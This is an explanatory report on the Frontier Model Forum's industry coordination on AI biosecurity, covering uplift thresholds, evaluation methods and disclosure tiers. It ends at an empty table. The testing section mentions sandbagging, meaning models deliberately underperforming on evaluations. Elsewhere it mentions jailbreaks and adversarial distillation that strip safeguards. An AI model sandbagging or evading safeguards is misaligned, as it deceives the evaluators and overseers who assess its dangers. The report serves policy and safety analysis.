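# The Frontier Model Forum and industry coordination on AI biosecurity

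## What is the Frontier Model Forum, and why do rival AI companies work together on biological risk?

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit organisation through which six large developers of artificial intelligence (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) coordinate on the most severe risks that their products might create. These include the misuse of AI to make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, and advanced cyber attacks. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, going by the dates in the Forum's *Publications*. The six companies sell competing models to many of the same customers.

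A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the four founders' joint announcement, reserved the term for models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, that excludes almost every model on the market. The Forum has since loosened the definition in *Our mission* to cover any model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, so a company roughly a year behind the leader can still belong. The Forum chose the broader wording to bring in more of the firms that could contribute.

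The Forum's aims have since narrowed. Its founders had also promised to support the use of AI against climate change and cancer, but its mandates no longer include this. The three current mandates are to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help government, academia, civil society and industry share information. The Forum runs a workstream on biology, called AI-Bio, and four others on cyber attacks, nuclear risk, the security of AI systems and the companies' risk policies.

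### Who runs it and who pays

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business leagues and trade associations rather than charities. Such organisations may lobby, but the Forum has a policy against it. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, whose appointment the founders announced in October 2023, keeps to that policy in public. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that he would refrain from advocating specific measures. He then recommended that policymakers build on existing channels for sharing information rather than create new ones, which comes close to advocacy. The Forum also answered five US government consultations between September 2024 and March 2026. When the Forum began, Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer, told Fortune (2023) that lobbying, broadly defined, can include any organisation's attempt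 to influence policymaking.

An operating board of company representatives oversees the director. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six members, one from each firm. Four hold posts in policy or public affairs, such as head of global affairs at Anthropic and head of national security policy at OpenAI, and none has a job title in biology. The biological expertise comes from a working group below the board, where specialists from inside and outside the companies meet bi-monthly. In 2023 the founders also planned an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", but the Forum's current description of its governance includes only the director and the operating board.

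Member firms pay for all this through fees. The Forum reported operating revenue of $2 million for its 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. Programmes accounted for 55 percent of its spending in one year and 61 percent in the other, and most of the rest went to administration. The Forum does not state the fee on its membership page or in its annual report, nor does it give a headcount. If all of the 2025 revenue came from fees, the average would be half a million dollars a company, a small sum for firms of this size. Research grants come from a separate AI Safety Fund, which the four founders and several philanthropic donors set up in late 2023.

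### The worry about biology

Making a biological weapon has always taken skill as well as intent. Published papers contain much of the theory, but laboratory work often fails for obscure reasons, and people mostly learn to fix these problems through practice and from colleagues. This has been a barrier for anyone with a motive but no training. The fear is that an AI model that can answer questions at any hour, and work out why a particular attempt failed, could provide some of the skill such a person lacks.

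As early as autumn 2023, the Forum warned that future language models without appropriate safeguards "could accelerate a bad actor's efforts to misuse biology" within 36 months, according to The Stack, a technology news site. That forecast runs to autumn 2026. The Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* describes two concerns, that AI might amplify existing biological threats and that it might introduce new ones. Untrained people are mainly relevant to the first concern, while the second has more to do with biological tools. These are AI models or programs trained on biological data to predict or design molecules and other biological systems. In July 2026, the Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* raised the possibility that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) could operate several such tools together, which might make specialist methods available to more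 people.

Specialists use the term *uplift* for how much more a person can do with a model than without it. A model that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook, even if the transcript looks alarming. Measured uplift also depends on what "without it" includes. If the comparison group may use last year's AI models, each new model can show only a small gain over its predecessor while the total gain over a world without AI keeps growing.

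Most of the relevant knowledge is *dual-use*, meaning that it can be used for both good and harm. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may need the same answer about the same virus, and a model usually cannot distinguish between them. Removing the subject from a model would therefore also remove much of the model's value to medicine.

Biology also poses *information hazards*, which are risks that arise when true information spreads, and safety work can create them too. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* that publishing test results could raise awareness of how to misuse AI and so increase the risk being studied. Domain experts therefore review the workstream's papers before release.

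Companies turn these concerns into rules through a *safety framework*, a published policy that sets out which capabilities trigger further assessment or safeguards. The level at which the policy requires action is called a *threshold*. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) records that all six member firms have such frameworks and describe safeguards against misuse in them. The frameworks followed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which governments and companies agreed to around the time of a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company still writes its own framework and sets its own threshold.

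### Why competitors might coordinate

Learning how to test a model for biological danger costs much more than sharing that knowledge. One test that the AI Safety Fund supported, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions, with original photographs and micrographs, and experts had to validate them. If six companies each built such a test, they would spend six times the money and nobody could compare their results. Testing is harder in biology than in computer security, where an evaluator can let a model attack a simulated network and see whether it gets in. SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the virology test, argues in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that biological risk is harder to observe, measure and understand than cyber risk. Scientists would normally share their methods by publishing them, but the information hazard limits what they can publish here, so a private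 meeting of developers has a use that it would lack in most fields.

Each company also has a stake in the quality of its rivals' safeguards, because an attacker can try every company's model. Suppose that six companies offer equally capable models, and that each company's safeguards fail against a determined user one time in a hundred. A user who tries all six succeeds about 6 percent of the time. If one company's safeguards instead fail half the time, the figure rises to about 52 percent, and the other five companies' stronger safeguards offer little protection. These figures treat the six attempts as independent, which they may not be, since one jailbreak (an input that makes a model give answers its safeguards should block) can work on several models.

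By the same reasoning, the Forum's six companies can reduce the risk only so far on their own. Elon Musk's xAI is not a member, and neither are the Chinese developers. Meserole warned Congress about another problem, adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission. The new model gains the stronger one's capabilities without its safeguards. If someone then releases the copy openly, malicious users can exploit it without having to get around any safeguards. Meserole was discussing cyber attacks, but the mechanism is not specific to them.

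Caution also costs money. Because the knowledge is dual-use, strict safeguards turn away legitimate scientists, who can switch to a more permissive competitor. Delaying a release to run more tests gives that competitor time. When companies follow a common standard, being careful no longer puts them at a disadvantage to one another.

The Forum is much better suited to securing such a standard if each company would willingly be careful as long as the others were. The obstacle would then be uncertainty about what the others will do, which regular meetings, shared definitions and published frameworks do a lot to reduce. But a company might prefer to relax its own safeguards while its rivals kept theirs, and only some kind of penalty would change that preference.

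### Why they might not

Companies have reason to be vague about what their models can do in biology and how their safeguards work, which makes cooperation harder. A competitor can use a detailed account of a model's abilities to infer some of the trade secrets behind its training, and an attacker can use a detailed account of a safeguard to find its weaknesses.

Competition law is a more awkward problem, because the most useful agreements are the most likely to raise antitrust concerns. If rivals jointly decide when to withhold a product or which customers to refuse, antitrust authorities can investigate them even if the motive is public safety. Meserole told Congress in June 2026 that companies needed clear guidance on what security information they may share under existing antitrust and export control law. By then the Forum was almost three years old, and its members had signed an agreement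 to share such information more than a year earlier.

Legal liability also discourages companies from sharing information. A company that warns its competitors about a dangerous capability in its own model creates a record that it knew about the danger, which a court might later ask to see. Meserole raised a related worry that government agencies may have to publicly disclose information that companies volunteer to them.

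The members also disagree about how much coordination is desirable. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected calls for industry-wide coordination on safety standards and holds that each company should answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Meta is still listed as a Forum member, which is consistent with Zuckerberg's position only if membership commits a company to little.

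### What the AI-Bio workstream has published

Issue briefs make up most of the Forum's public output on biology. The rest is a comment to the US government and *Latest from the FMF*, an update on research grants.

| Date | Output | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2024 | Comment to the US AI Safety Institute | Safety of chemical and biological AI models |
| 20 December 2024 | *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* | Kinds of test |
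| 18 March 2025 | *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* | How widely to share test results |
| 12 May 2025 | *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* | The capability that should trigger further action |
| 13 June 2025 | *Latest from the FMF* | Grants for virology and bacterial tests |
| 30 July 2025 | *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* | Safeguards |
| 7 July 2026 | *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* | Testing in several languages, for biological and other severe risks |
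| 31 July 2026 | *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* | AI agents combined with biological tools |

The Frontier Model Forum published four briefs on biology in under eight months, then none for more than eleven months. During that gap it published papers on cyber risk, nuclear security, distillation and incident reporting, although the AI Safety Fund's November 2025 grants did include biosecurity. The Forum's newest release, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, presents a common method for scoring how dangerous a successful jailbreak is and is open for public comment until 21 December 2026. Executives from five member firms endorsed the framework in the announcement, but none from Meta did. The Forum's list of publications contains no equivalent for biology.

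### Advice without compulsion

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* lists the conditions for joining. A company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and disclose its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them. It must show that its internal reviews can delay or suspend a release, and that it supports third-party testing. It must also take part in the Forum's activities and fund its safety work for at least three years.

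Companies must meet these requirements when they join, but the published terms contain no later audit, fine or procedure for expelling a company that weakens its safeguards. The founders promised a charter in 2023, and a private charter or set of bylaws could include such powers, but the Forum does not claim them in any public description of itself. Four of its five briefs on biology have the word "preliminary" in their titles. Meserole describes even the information-sharing agreement, which all six companies have signed, as voluntary. The Forum can advise its members but, as far as its public documents show, cannot compel them. Futurism's *Extracurricular Clubhouse* called it "mostly symbolic" in 2023 for much the same reason.

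Three of the Forum's founders now appear to want a stronger body. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). It would be modelled on the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokers. The companies hope to launch it by early 2027 and without government oversight, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the plan, 李 contrasts the new body with the Forum, writing that it would have more power to put standards into effect and might test models itself. Its membership rules are not settled, and the planners do not expect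 the first round of assessments to cover Meta.

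## What do the companies agree is a dangerous biological capability?

The six member firms each word their threshold for biological weapons differently. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025) compares the six wordings and concludes that they are slight variations on one idea, the *non-expert uplift threshold*. A model crosses this threshold when it can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them.

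The Forum advises companies to use the threshold mainly for deciding when a model needs further assessment or stronger safeguards. According to the Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), which followed in June, thresholds for severe risks in general also help developers decide when to pause or restrict a model. A novice using a model that crosses the threshold might still be unable to make a weapon. An attacker would also need a laboratory and dangerous materials, and the Forum accepts that information alone may not be enough.

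### Four ways to set a threshold

The simplest alternative to defining danger by what a model can do for a novice is a *compute threshold*, a limit on the processing power used to train a model. A company can apply it before the model exists, and more processing power has so far tended to produce more capable models. But it is a poor guide to danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (February 2025), a more general brief, points out that better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less computing power than expected. A compute threshold would miss that model, and would also flag many large models with harmless abilities for evaluation. The Forum considers it a first filter at best.

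A *risk threshold* sets a limit on harm itself, usually as a probability and a severity. For example, a hypothetical limit might be a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people. This is the most direct measure of what people care about. Aviation regulators use something similar when they set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but they have long records of how aircraft fail. Nobody has such records for AI-assisted biological attacks, so any estimate would be very uncertain. Someone would also have to decide what chance of mass death is acceptable, and the Forum thinks companies should not decide that alone.

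A *capability threshold* specifies something a model can do, such as giving reliable expert help with a dangerous laboratory procedure. Companies can test for this more easily than they can estimate risk, and it is more directly related to the danger than processing power is. But a capability threshold doesn't account for who will have access to the model or how they will use it. Companies nevertheless use this type of threshold most, including companies outside the Forum. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a report by METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published safety policies, half of them not Forum members. Every policy in the first edition of the report, from August 2024, used capability thresholds.

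An *outcome-based threshold* is defined by a harmful scenario, such as a non-expert creating a biological weapon. The company tests how much its model would contribute to that scenario. Meta uses this approach, which connects a model's abilities to real harms. But realistic and comprehensive scenarios are hard to write, and a company can only test the ones it has thought of.

The non-expert uplift threshold combines elements of the capability and outcome-based types. It concerns a model's ability to help non-experts, and defines that ability by what they could then do. It does not include an estimate of how many people might attempt an attack or how many would succeed.

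### One idea in six wordings

The table below gives each company's threshold for people with little expertise, as the Frontier Model Forum recorded it in May 2025. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and STEM for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

| Company | Whose ability rises | Compared with what | To do what | How much help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not a subject-matter expert | Other publicly available research or tools | Reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon | "Material uplift" |
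| Anthropic | People with basic STEM backgrounds | Online resources of 2023 | Obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons | "Significantly assist" |
| Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) | An actor with few resources | Not stated | Cause a mass casualty event | "Significantly assist", giving a "substantial increase" in ability |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Other publicly available research or tools | Succeed at complex chemical and biological work | "Sufficient" capability |
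| Microsoft | An actor with low skill | Not stated | Develop and deliver a known CBRN threat | "Significantly lowers the barriers" |
| OpenAI | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Create known biological or chemical threats | "Meaningful" assistance |

Amazon's threshold requires that a person could reliably produce *and* deploy a weapon. Under Anthropic's 2025 wording, significant help with obtaining, producing *or* deploying one was enough. A model that helped only with production could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold and stay below Amazon's.

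The companies also have different people in mind. Google DeepMind defines the actor by resources rather than knowledge, so a biologist with a doctorate and no money could qualify. Microsoft has three levels. It puts help for a low-skilled actor at the highest, "Critical", and help for a medium-skilled actor, such as someone with a STEM education, at the next, "High". OpenAI puts help for a novice at "High", the lower of its two levels in the Forum's list. The two companies are closer than these labels suggest, since OpenAI's novice has some technical background and may be much the same person as Microsoft's medium-skilled actor.

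The Forum writes that all the thresholds describe the uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", but Meta's wording, as the Forum reproduces it, contains none of these words. It refers to *sufficient* capabilities, so Meta's threshold depends on whether someone could now succeed, while the others depend on how much a model has improved the chances. A model could greatly improve a novice's chances without making success likely.

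### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline can change whether a model is judged dangerous. Suppose novices attempt a demanding task that stands in for weapons work, and 30 percent succeed with a new model. Without it, 20 percent succeed using everything else available today, 12 percent using only the resources of 2023, and 10 percent using only those of 2021. The percentages are invented, but the baselines are those in the companies' frameworks as of May 2025.

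| Baseline | Success without the model | Success with it | Ratio | Whose baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's other resources | 20% | 30% | 1.5 | Amazon, Meta |
| Resources of 2023 | 12% | 30% | 2.5 | Anthropic |
| Resources of 2021 | 10% | 30% | 3 | OpenAI |

The model is the same in every row. If all four companies agreed that "significant" meant at least doubling a novice's chances, Anthropic and OpenAI would have to treat the model as dangerous, while Amazon and Meta would not. Agreeing on a number would not help much unless the companies also agreed on a baseline.

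The gap grows with time. Suppose the next model raises success to 40 percent, and by then other companies' models let novices reach 30 percent. Compared with the resources available by then, the new model raises success to only 1.33 times the baseline, a smaller increase than its predecessor gave. The increase is fourfold if the baseline is still the resources of 2021. The Frontier Model Forum calls this changing baseline a "shifting goalpost" and warns that it can hide dangerous increases in what models can do.

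A fixed baseline year also has drawbacks. If a rival's model already lets 29 percent of novices succeed, withholding one that lets 30 percent succeed prevents very little, but a company using the 2021 baseline would have to treat it as a threefold increase. The Forum suspects that a fixed baseline may become too inflexible as the world changes. Testing against an old baseline also gets harder over time, because researchers cannot recreate the internet of 2021 for volunteers or undo what they have since learned from chatbots.

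Today's resources are the better baseline for a company that wants to know whether another release will increase the danger. A government deciding whether to tighten controls on laboratories or DNA orders needs to know how much the danger has grown in total, so it is better off using a fixed year. Companies could serve both purposes by publishing success rates instead of only a verdict. The Forum left the choice of baseline open.

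### What "significant" leaves open

Even with an agreed baseline, each company would have to decide how much help is too much. The Forum acknowledges that developers must use their own judgement and that this makes results harder to compare across companies. It suggested that a shared industry definition might be useful.

A critic of OpenAI's threshold observed in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it is unclear whether the "High" level means enabling 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. The difference matters because so many people use these models. If a million people with a basic technical background had access and bad intentions were spread evenly among them, 0.01 percent would be 100 people. A model that saves a novice six months might also count as significant help, even if the novice would have succeeded eventually. The Forum's description of the threshold includes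 reductions in the time, resources or expertise required, but it doesn't indicate how to weigh these against each other.

Some vagueness is defensible. Companies' tests change quickly, so a figure chosen in 2025 might be meaningless by 2026. A published figure would also give a company under commercial pressure a target to stay just below. But vagueness lets the company that wants to sell a model decide whether its capabilities are dangerous, and outsiders who disagree have no agreed standard to appeal to.

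### Experts and states

The Forum reported full agreement only on the importance of measuring uplift for people with low skill. One reason to start with this group is its size. A May 2025 note in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the threats behind the policy's non-expert threshold involve large numbers of users with access to a model without safeguards.

Experts are fewer but could do more damage, especially with a new weapon that nobody has prepared for. In May 2025, OpenAI's "Critical" level covered a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat. It also covered a model that, once connected to tools and equipment, could make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. Microsoft had levels for experts working on both known and novel threats. Anthropic had a separate threshold for substantially helping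 moderately resourced state programmes, which already employ expert teams. The wording the Forum recorded for Amazon and Google DeepMind has no separate level for experts or states.

A definition of "significant" that suits novices may be useless for experts. Suppose that 60 percent of expert teams succeed at a task without a model and 75 percent succeed with it. The model has multiplied their chances by only 1.25, and a rule that required a doubling could never apply to them, because twice 60 percent is more than 100 percent. Yet the increase of 15 percentage points is larger than the 10 points that the novices gained over today's resources, and each success could have worse consequences.

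State programmes are harder still to assess, because they can build or train their own models and no company can recruit them for a trial. The Forum deferred this subject, writing that future work might examine other threats and their thresholds in more detail.

### What counts as evidence

The Forum named five capabilities that would strongly suggest a model had reached the non-expert threshold:

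- expert-level scientific reasoning about biological threats
- help with acquiring materials and equipment
- help with design and formulation
- help with release or deployment
- autonomous biological research and development

Each task corresponds to a bottleneck, a stage where someone without help would probably get stuck. The model should perform the task "significantly better" than other available resources, so the two unsettled questions, how much better and compared with what, apply here too.

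The Forum advises companies to use several evaluations and other sources of evidence, rather than a single test, and to consider how a model's capabilities interact (the next section covers the kinds of test). This is sensible, because a model that is excellent at scientific reasoning but can't help with materials may leave a novice no better off. But the Forum acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination of results is enough to show that a model is dangerous, so two companies could both follow the advice and reach opposite conclusions from the same results.

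The evidence also does not match the threshold. Expert-level reasoning and autonomous research are abilities of the model, while the threshold concerns what a novice can do with it. A novice may not know which questions to ask, or may fail in the lab despite good instructions. The Forum lists as an open question how a model's test results translate into actual risk.

### How the thresholds have changed since 2025

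The companies still share the idea of non-expert uplift, but their wording has diverged as Anthropic and Google have both rewritten their thresholds.

| Threshold | May 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-experts | Significant help with obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons, compared with online resources of 2023 | Significant help with making or obtaining, and also deploying, chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage; no baseline stated |
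| Anthropic, experts | Substantial uplift to moderately resourced state programmes | Replacing the world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need, compared with a world that has only the AI models of 2023 |
| Google, main level | Significant help for actors with few resources, substantially increasing their ability to cause mass casualties | Uplift to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI |
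| Google, lower level | None in the Forum's list | Uplift to the same actors that creates a material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm |

Anthropic made its main changes in February 2026, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Its two biological thresholds are now called CB-1, for known weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones, according to the online notes *CB Threat Models* and *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' documents. CB-1 is harder to meet than the 2025 threshold, which a model could meet by helping with one stage. The person it helps must now also be able to deploy the weapon, and the weapon must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic also dropped the assumption that the attacker has funding and up to a year to work.

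CB-2 has changed twice. In February 2026 it covered models that could significantly help threat actors, such as expert-backed teams, make and deploy weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. In May, Anthropic replaced "significantly help" with a more concrete test. A model crosses the threshold if it can stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, so that a well-resourced team could design and deploy a novel weapon without recruiting one. In footnotes, Anthropic defines "small" as hundreds of people and "well-resourced" as having millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. The potential damage now only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19.

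According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic described the May revision as a clarification and not a change of substance, but that is hard to reconcile with the two texts. The May threshold requires less harm than the February one but more ability from the model. A model that gave expert teams substantial help without replacing a top specialist could have crossed the February threshold but not the May one.

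Anthropic also changed how it uses thresholds. When it published version 3.0 of its policy, it explained that its earlier policy had relied on if-then commitments, under which the company should introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a given capability. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry and will not promise to do alone. In version 3.4, Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and admits that one company's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

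Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) has moved closer to a risk threshold by using the term "expected harm", which normally means the probability of harm multiplied by its size. The Forum had judged this the most direct measure and the hardest to estimate. Google no longer requires that the help be "significant", but the additional harm must be "severe", which the framework's glossary does not quantify. Google now uses "significant" at its lower level to describe a smaller amount of harm, while the Forum's brief uses it to describe a large amount of help, so a reader comparing the two documents could easily confuse the two meanings.

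OpenAI's wording in the Forum's comparison comes from its *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025). OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May 2026 to show how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union, but said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. In August 2026 OpenAI was still using it to grade models' cyber capabilities as High or Critical. Meta and Microsoft may also have revised their wordings since May 2025, so a comparison of all six companies holds only for that date.

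The companies have converged somewhat on the baseline. Google now compares its models with a world without generative AI, and OpenAI's year, 2021, predates ChatGPT. The threshold in Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* refers to "publicly available research or tools", which would seem to include other companies' chatbots. But researchers from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights interpreted the baseline more narrowly when they designed a trial around these thresholds, giving the group without the model a traditional search engine (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). In the invented example, that choice would move Amazon's result from 1.5 towards 3 without any change in the wording of its threshold.

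Even after one of its models has reached a threshold, Google may consider what other public models can do as one of several factors in judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google reasons that releasing its model probably adds little risk if a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every company reasoned this way, the model with the weakest safeguards would lower the standard for all the others.

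### Has anyone defined "significant"?

Gupta and colleagues come closest to a general definition. They treat uplift as material if it is statistically significant and meaningfully large. They define a non-expert in biology as someone who has completed at least one relevant college-level course but has not finished a degree in the subject. They include only attacks intended to cause 100 or more casualties.

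These definitions make a study much easier to repeat, and they show how much the companies differ. Anthropic gives an undergraduate STEM degree as an example of a basic technical background, so it would count a biology graduate as a non-expert, while Amazon's trial would exclude the same person as too qualified. A hundred casualties is also far less harm than COVID-19 caused, although Anthropic uses the COVID-19 comparison only for novel weapons.

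A statistically significant difference is one that chance alone would rarely produce. Significance depends heavily on the number of participants, so it is a limited guide to how dangerous a model is. In the earlier invented example, with 50 novices in each group, chance could easily explain a gap between 15 successes with the model and 10 with today's other resources. With 200 in each group, the same success rates would give 60 against 40, which is significant by the usual 5 percent standard, though the model is no more dangerous. Significance also depends on the baseline. Against the resources of 2021, a trial with 50 people in each group would probably be large enough, since 15 successes against 5 meets the same standard.

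A company therefore still has to decide what magnitude is meaningful. That decision depends on how much risk it will accept, which statistics cannot determine. Anthropic's revised CB-2 avoids the word "significantly" by describing a specific role the model must be able to fill, but CB-1, which corresponds to the threshold all six companies share, still relies on the word. In May 2025, the Forum suggested that the industry agree on what "significantly" means, but it has published no further brief on biosafety thresholds since then.

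## How should models be tested for that capability, and how much of the result should be published?

Companies have to use indirect tests, such as exam questions, simulated misuse or harmless laboratory tasks, to find out whether a model has crossed the non-expert uplift threshold, because they cannot let novices try to build a real weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (December 2024) classifies these tests by method and by subject, which the Forum calls the domain.

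### Four domains and six stages

Tests of *scientific knowledge* check whether a model knows general biology facts and concepts. Tests of *scientific reasoning* check whether it can do multi-step research work, such as reviewing the literature or interpreting a graph. Neither kind of test is about weapons, and a good student should do well on both.

Tests of *hazardous biological knowledge* cover what someone would need to know at a particular stage of creating a biological threat, including practical troubleshooting. The Forum names six stages: ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and amplify. Tests of *automated processes* check whether a model can carry out such steps itself instead of explaining them to a person.

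The Forum pairs these domains with three methods: benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies. Of the 18 public documents it listed as examples, 12 involve benchmarks, six red-teaming and six controlled studies, and some involve more than one method.

### What each method can and cannot show

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually graded automatically, so a company can easily repeat the test and compare models over time. A low score on an easy benchmark is good evidence that a model lacks an ability, but a high score is weaker evidence of danger, because answering written questions about laboratory problems is easier than helping a novice overcome them.

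Even a low score can mislead, because the model may have refused to answer or deliberately underperformed (known as *sandbagging*). The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (April 2025) advises companies to rule out both. Small benchmarks are also imprecise. If a model gets about half the questions right, the margin of error is roughly 17 percentage points on a 33-question test, compared with 5 to 6 points on a 322-question test.

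The format of the questions can also affect the result. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, report that OpenAI tested its o3 model on an early variant of the Virology Capabilities Test that had one correct answer per question. The model scored 59 percent, the same as its predecessor, o1. SecureBio later tested both models on the harder version it recommends, in which a model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent while o1 scored 35 percent. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

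In a *red-team exercise*, people, usually experts, act as attackers and change their approach as the model responds. They can discover risks that nobody thought to put in a benchmark and test whether safeguards hold. But the result depends on who takes part and how long they have, so if one team finds nothing, another team with more time might still find something. Red-teaming also reveals little about how often a problem occurs, so the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* suggests using it to find risks that other tests can then measure.

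A *controlled study* compares people who have a model with people who have only other resources, such as web search. It is the only one of the three methods that measures uplift directly. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that uplift should be a core safety metric and that current evaluations rely too much on static benchmarks, third-party annotations and red-teaming. This argument fits the Forum's threshold well.

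Controlled studies are slow, however, and still use substitutes. For *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who had run such studies. Researchers cannot recruit terrorists, so they must guess which volunteers resemble them. For safety, they may use a harmless agent, which may not pose the same difficulties as a dangerous one. A study that lasts a few days can't show what a novice would learn in months. Many interviewees were also very doubtful about studies in which volunteers only write a plan. The Forum's taxonomy accepts both computer-based and laboratory studies without ranking them (a later section describes the Forum's own laboratory trial).

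### Combining the tests

Because the best evidence is the slowest to collect, companies often start with quicker tests. In the sequence the Frontier Model Forum describes, a company first compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of a model it has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower, the company may be able to stop there. Otherwise, it tests whether the model can remove particular bottlenecks, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. If no bottleneck remains, it simulates a large part of an attack scenario, with some novices using the model and others without it. In practice, companies may run these steps in parallel.

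A company's strongest new model will rarely pass the first check, because it usually outperforms its predecessors. The comparison also has the shifting baseline problem described in the previous section, as McCaslin and colleagues warn.

Companies also have to decide whether to test with safeguards on or off. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes *maximal capability evaluations*, which look for the most a model can do without safeguards, from *safeguard evaluations*, which measure what it will still do with them in place. Testing without safeguards matters because a jailbreak could expose the underlying ability. But removing safeguards can make a model perform worse. McCaslin and colleagues cite two chemical and biological tests in which an OpenAI model scored higher with its safeguards than without them, so testing only one version can underestimate what the model can do.

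The taxonomy covers language models, and newer systems fit it less well. In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum warned that combining AI agents with biological tools may create capabilities that evaluators would miss by testing either one alone. A company could therefore test a model thoroughly and still underestimate what it can do with specialised software. In 2024, the Forum expected that the field would need new kinds of tests, but its list of publications shows no revised taxonomy.

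### Three tiers of disclosure

A company that publishes a test in full lets other scientists check and repeat it, but may also create an information hazard. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) divides information into three tiers to balance this benefit against the risk.

Tier 1 is public. It includes the research question, the general method, the models tested, an example question, the main results and the study's limitations. If the benchmark is public, the company should publish its methods and results in full.

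Tier 2 is for "trusted networks", such as government agencies, selected researchers and other AI developers. It includes detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results and *fully specified threat models*, meaning complete descriptions of the attacks the company is worried about. It also includes *elicitation* techniques, which evaluators use to get the best performance from a model, for example by giving it software tools or fine-tuning it (training it further) for the task.

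Tier 3, the private tier, covers specific vulnerabilities, private datasets and the data used to make a model better at biological tests. Only those responsible for guarding against the model's risks should have this information, usually the developer and sometimes a government agency.

The Forum advises evaluators to share information more widely only when they are confident that doing so will cause no harm. Eight of the 18 categories of information can change tier depending on the results. However, the Forum does not specify who decides which researchers are trusted, so a company could exclude its critics.

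The Forum's advice is stricter for controlled uplift studies than for public benchmarks. The public can learn who took part and the main result, but the Forum recommends keeping the detailed methods private or within trusted networks. The public therefore gets little detail about the tests that come closest to measuring the threshold.

### Sorting an invented report

Suppose a company tests a model on 200 private questions about fixing failed virology experiments. The model scores 62 percent, while a group of 12 virologists averages 40 percent. The company also runs a public biology benchmark and discovers a way around the model's safeguards. Under the Forum's guidelines, the company would divide its report roughly as follows.

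| Item in the report | Tier | What could change |
|---|---|---|
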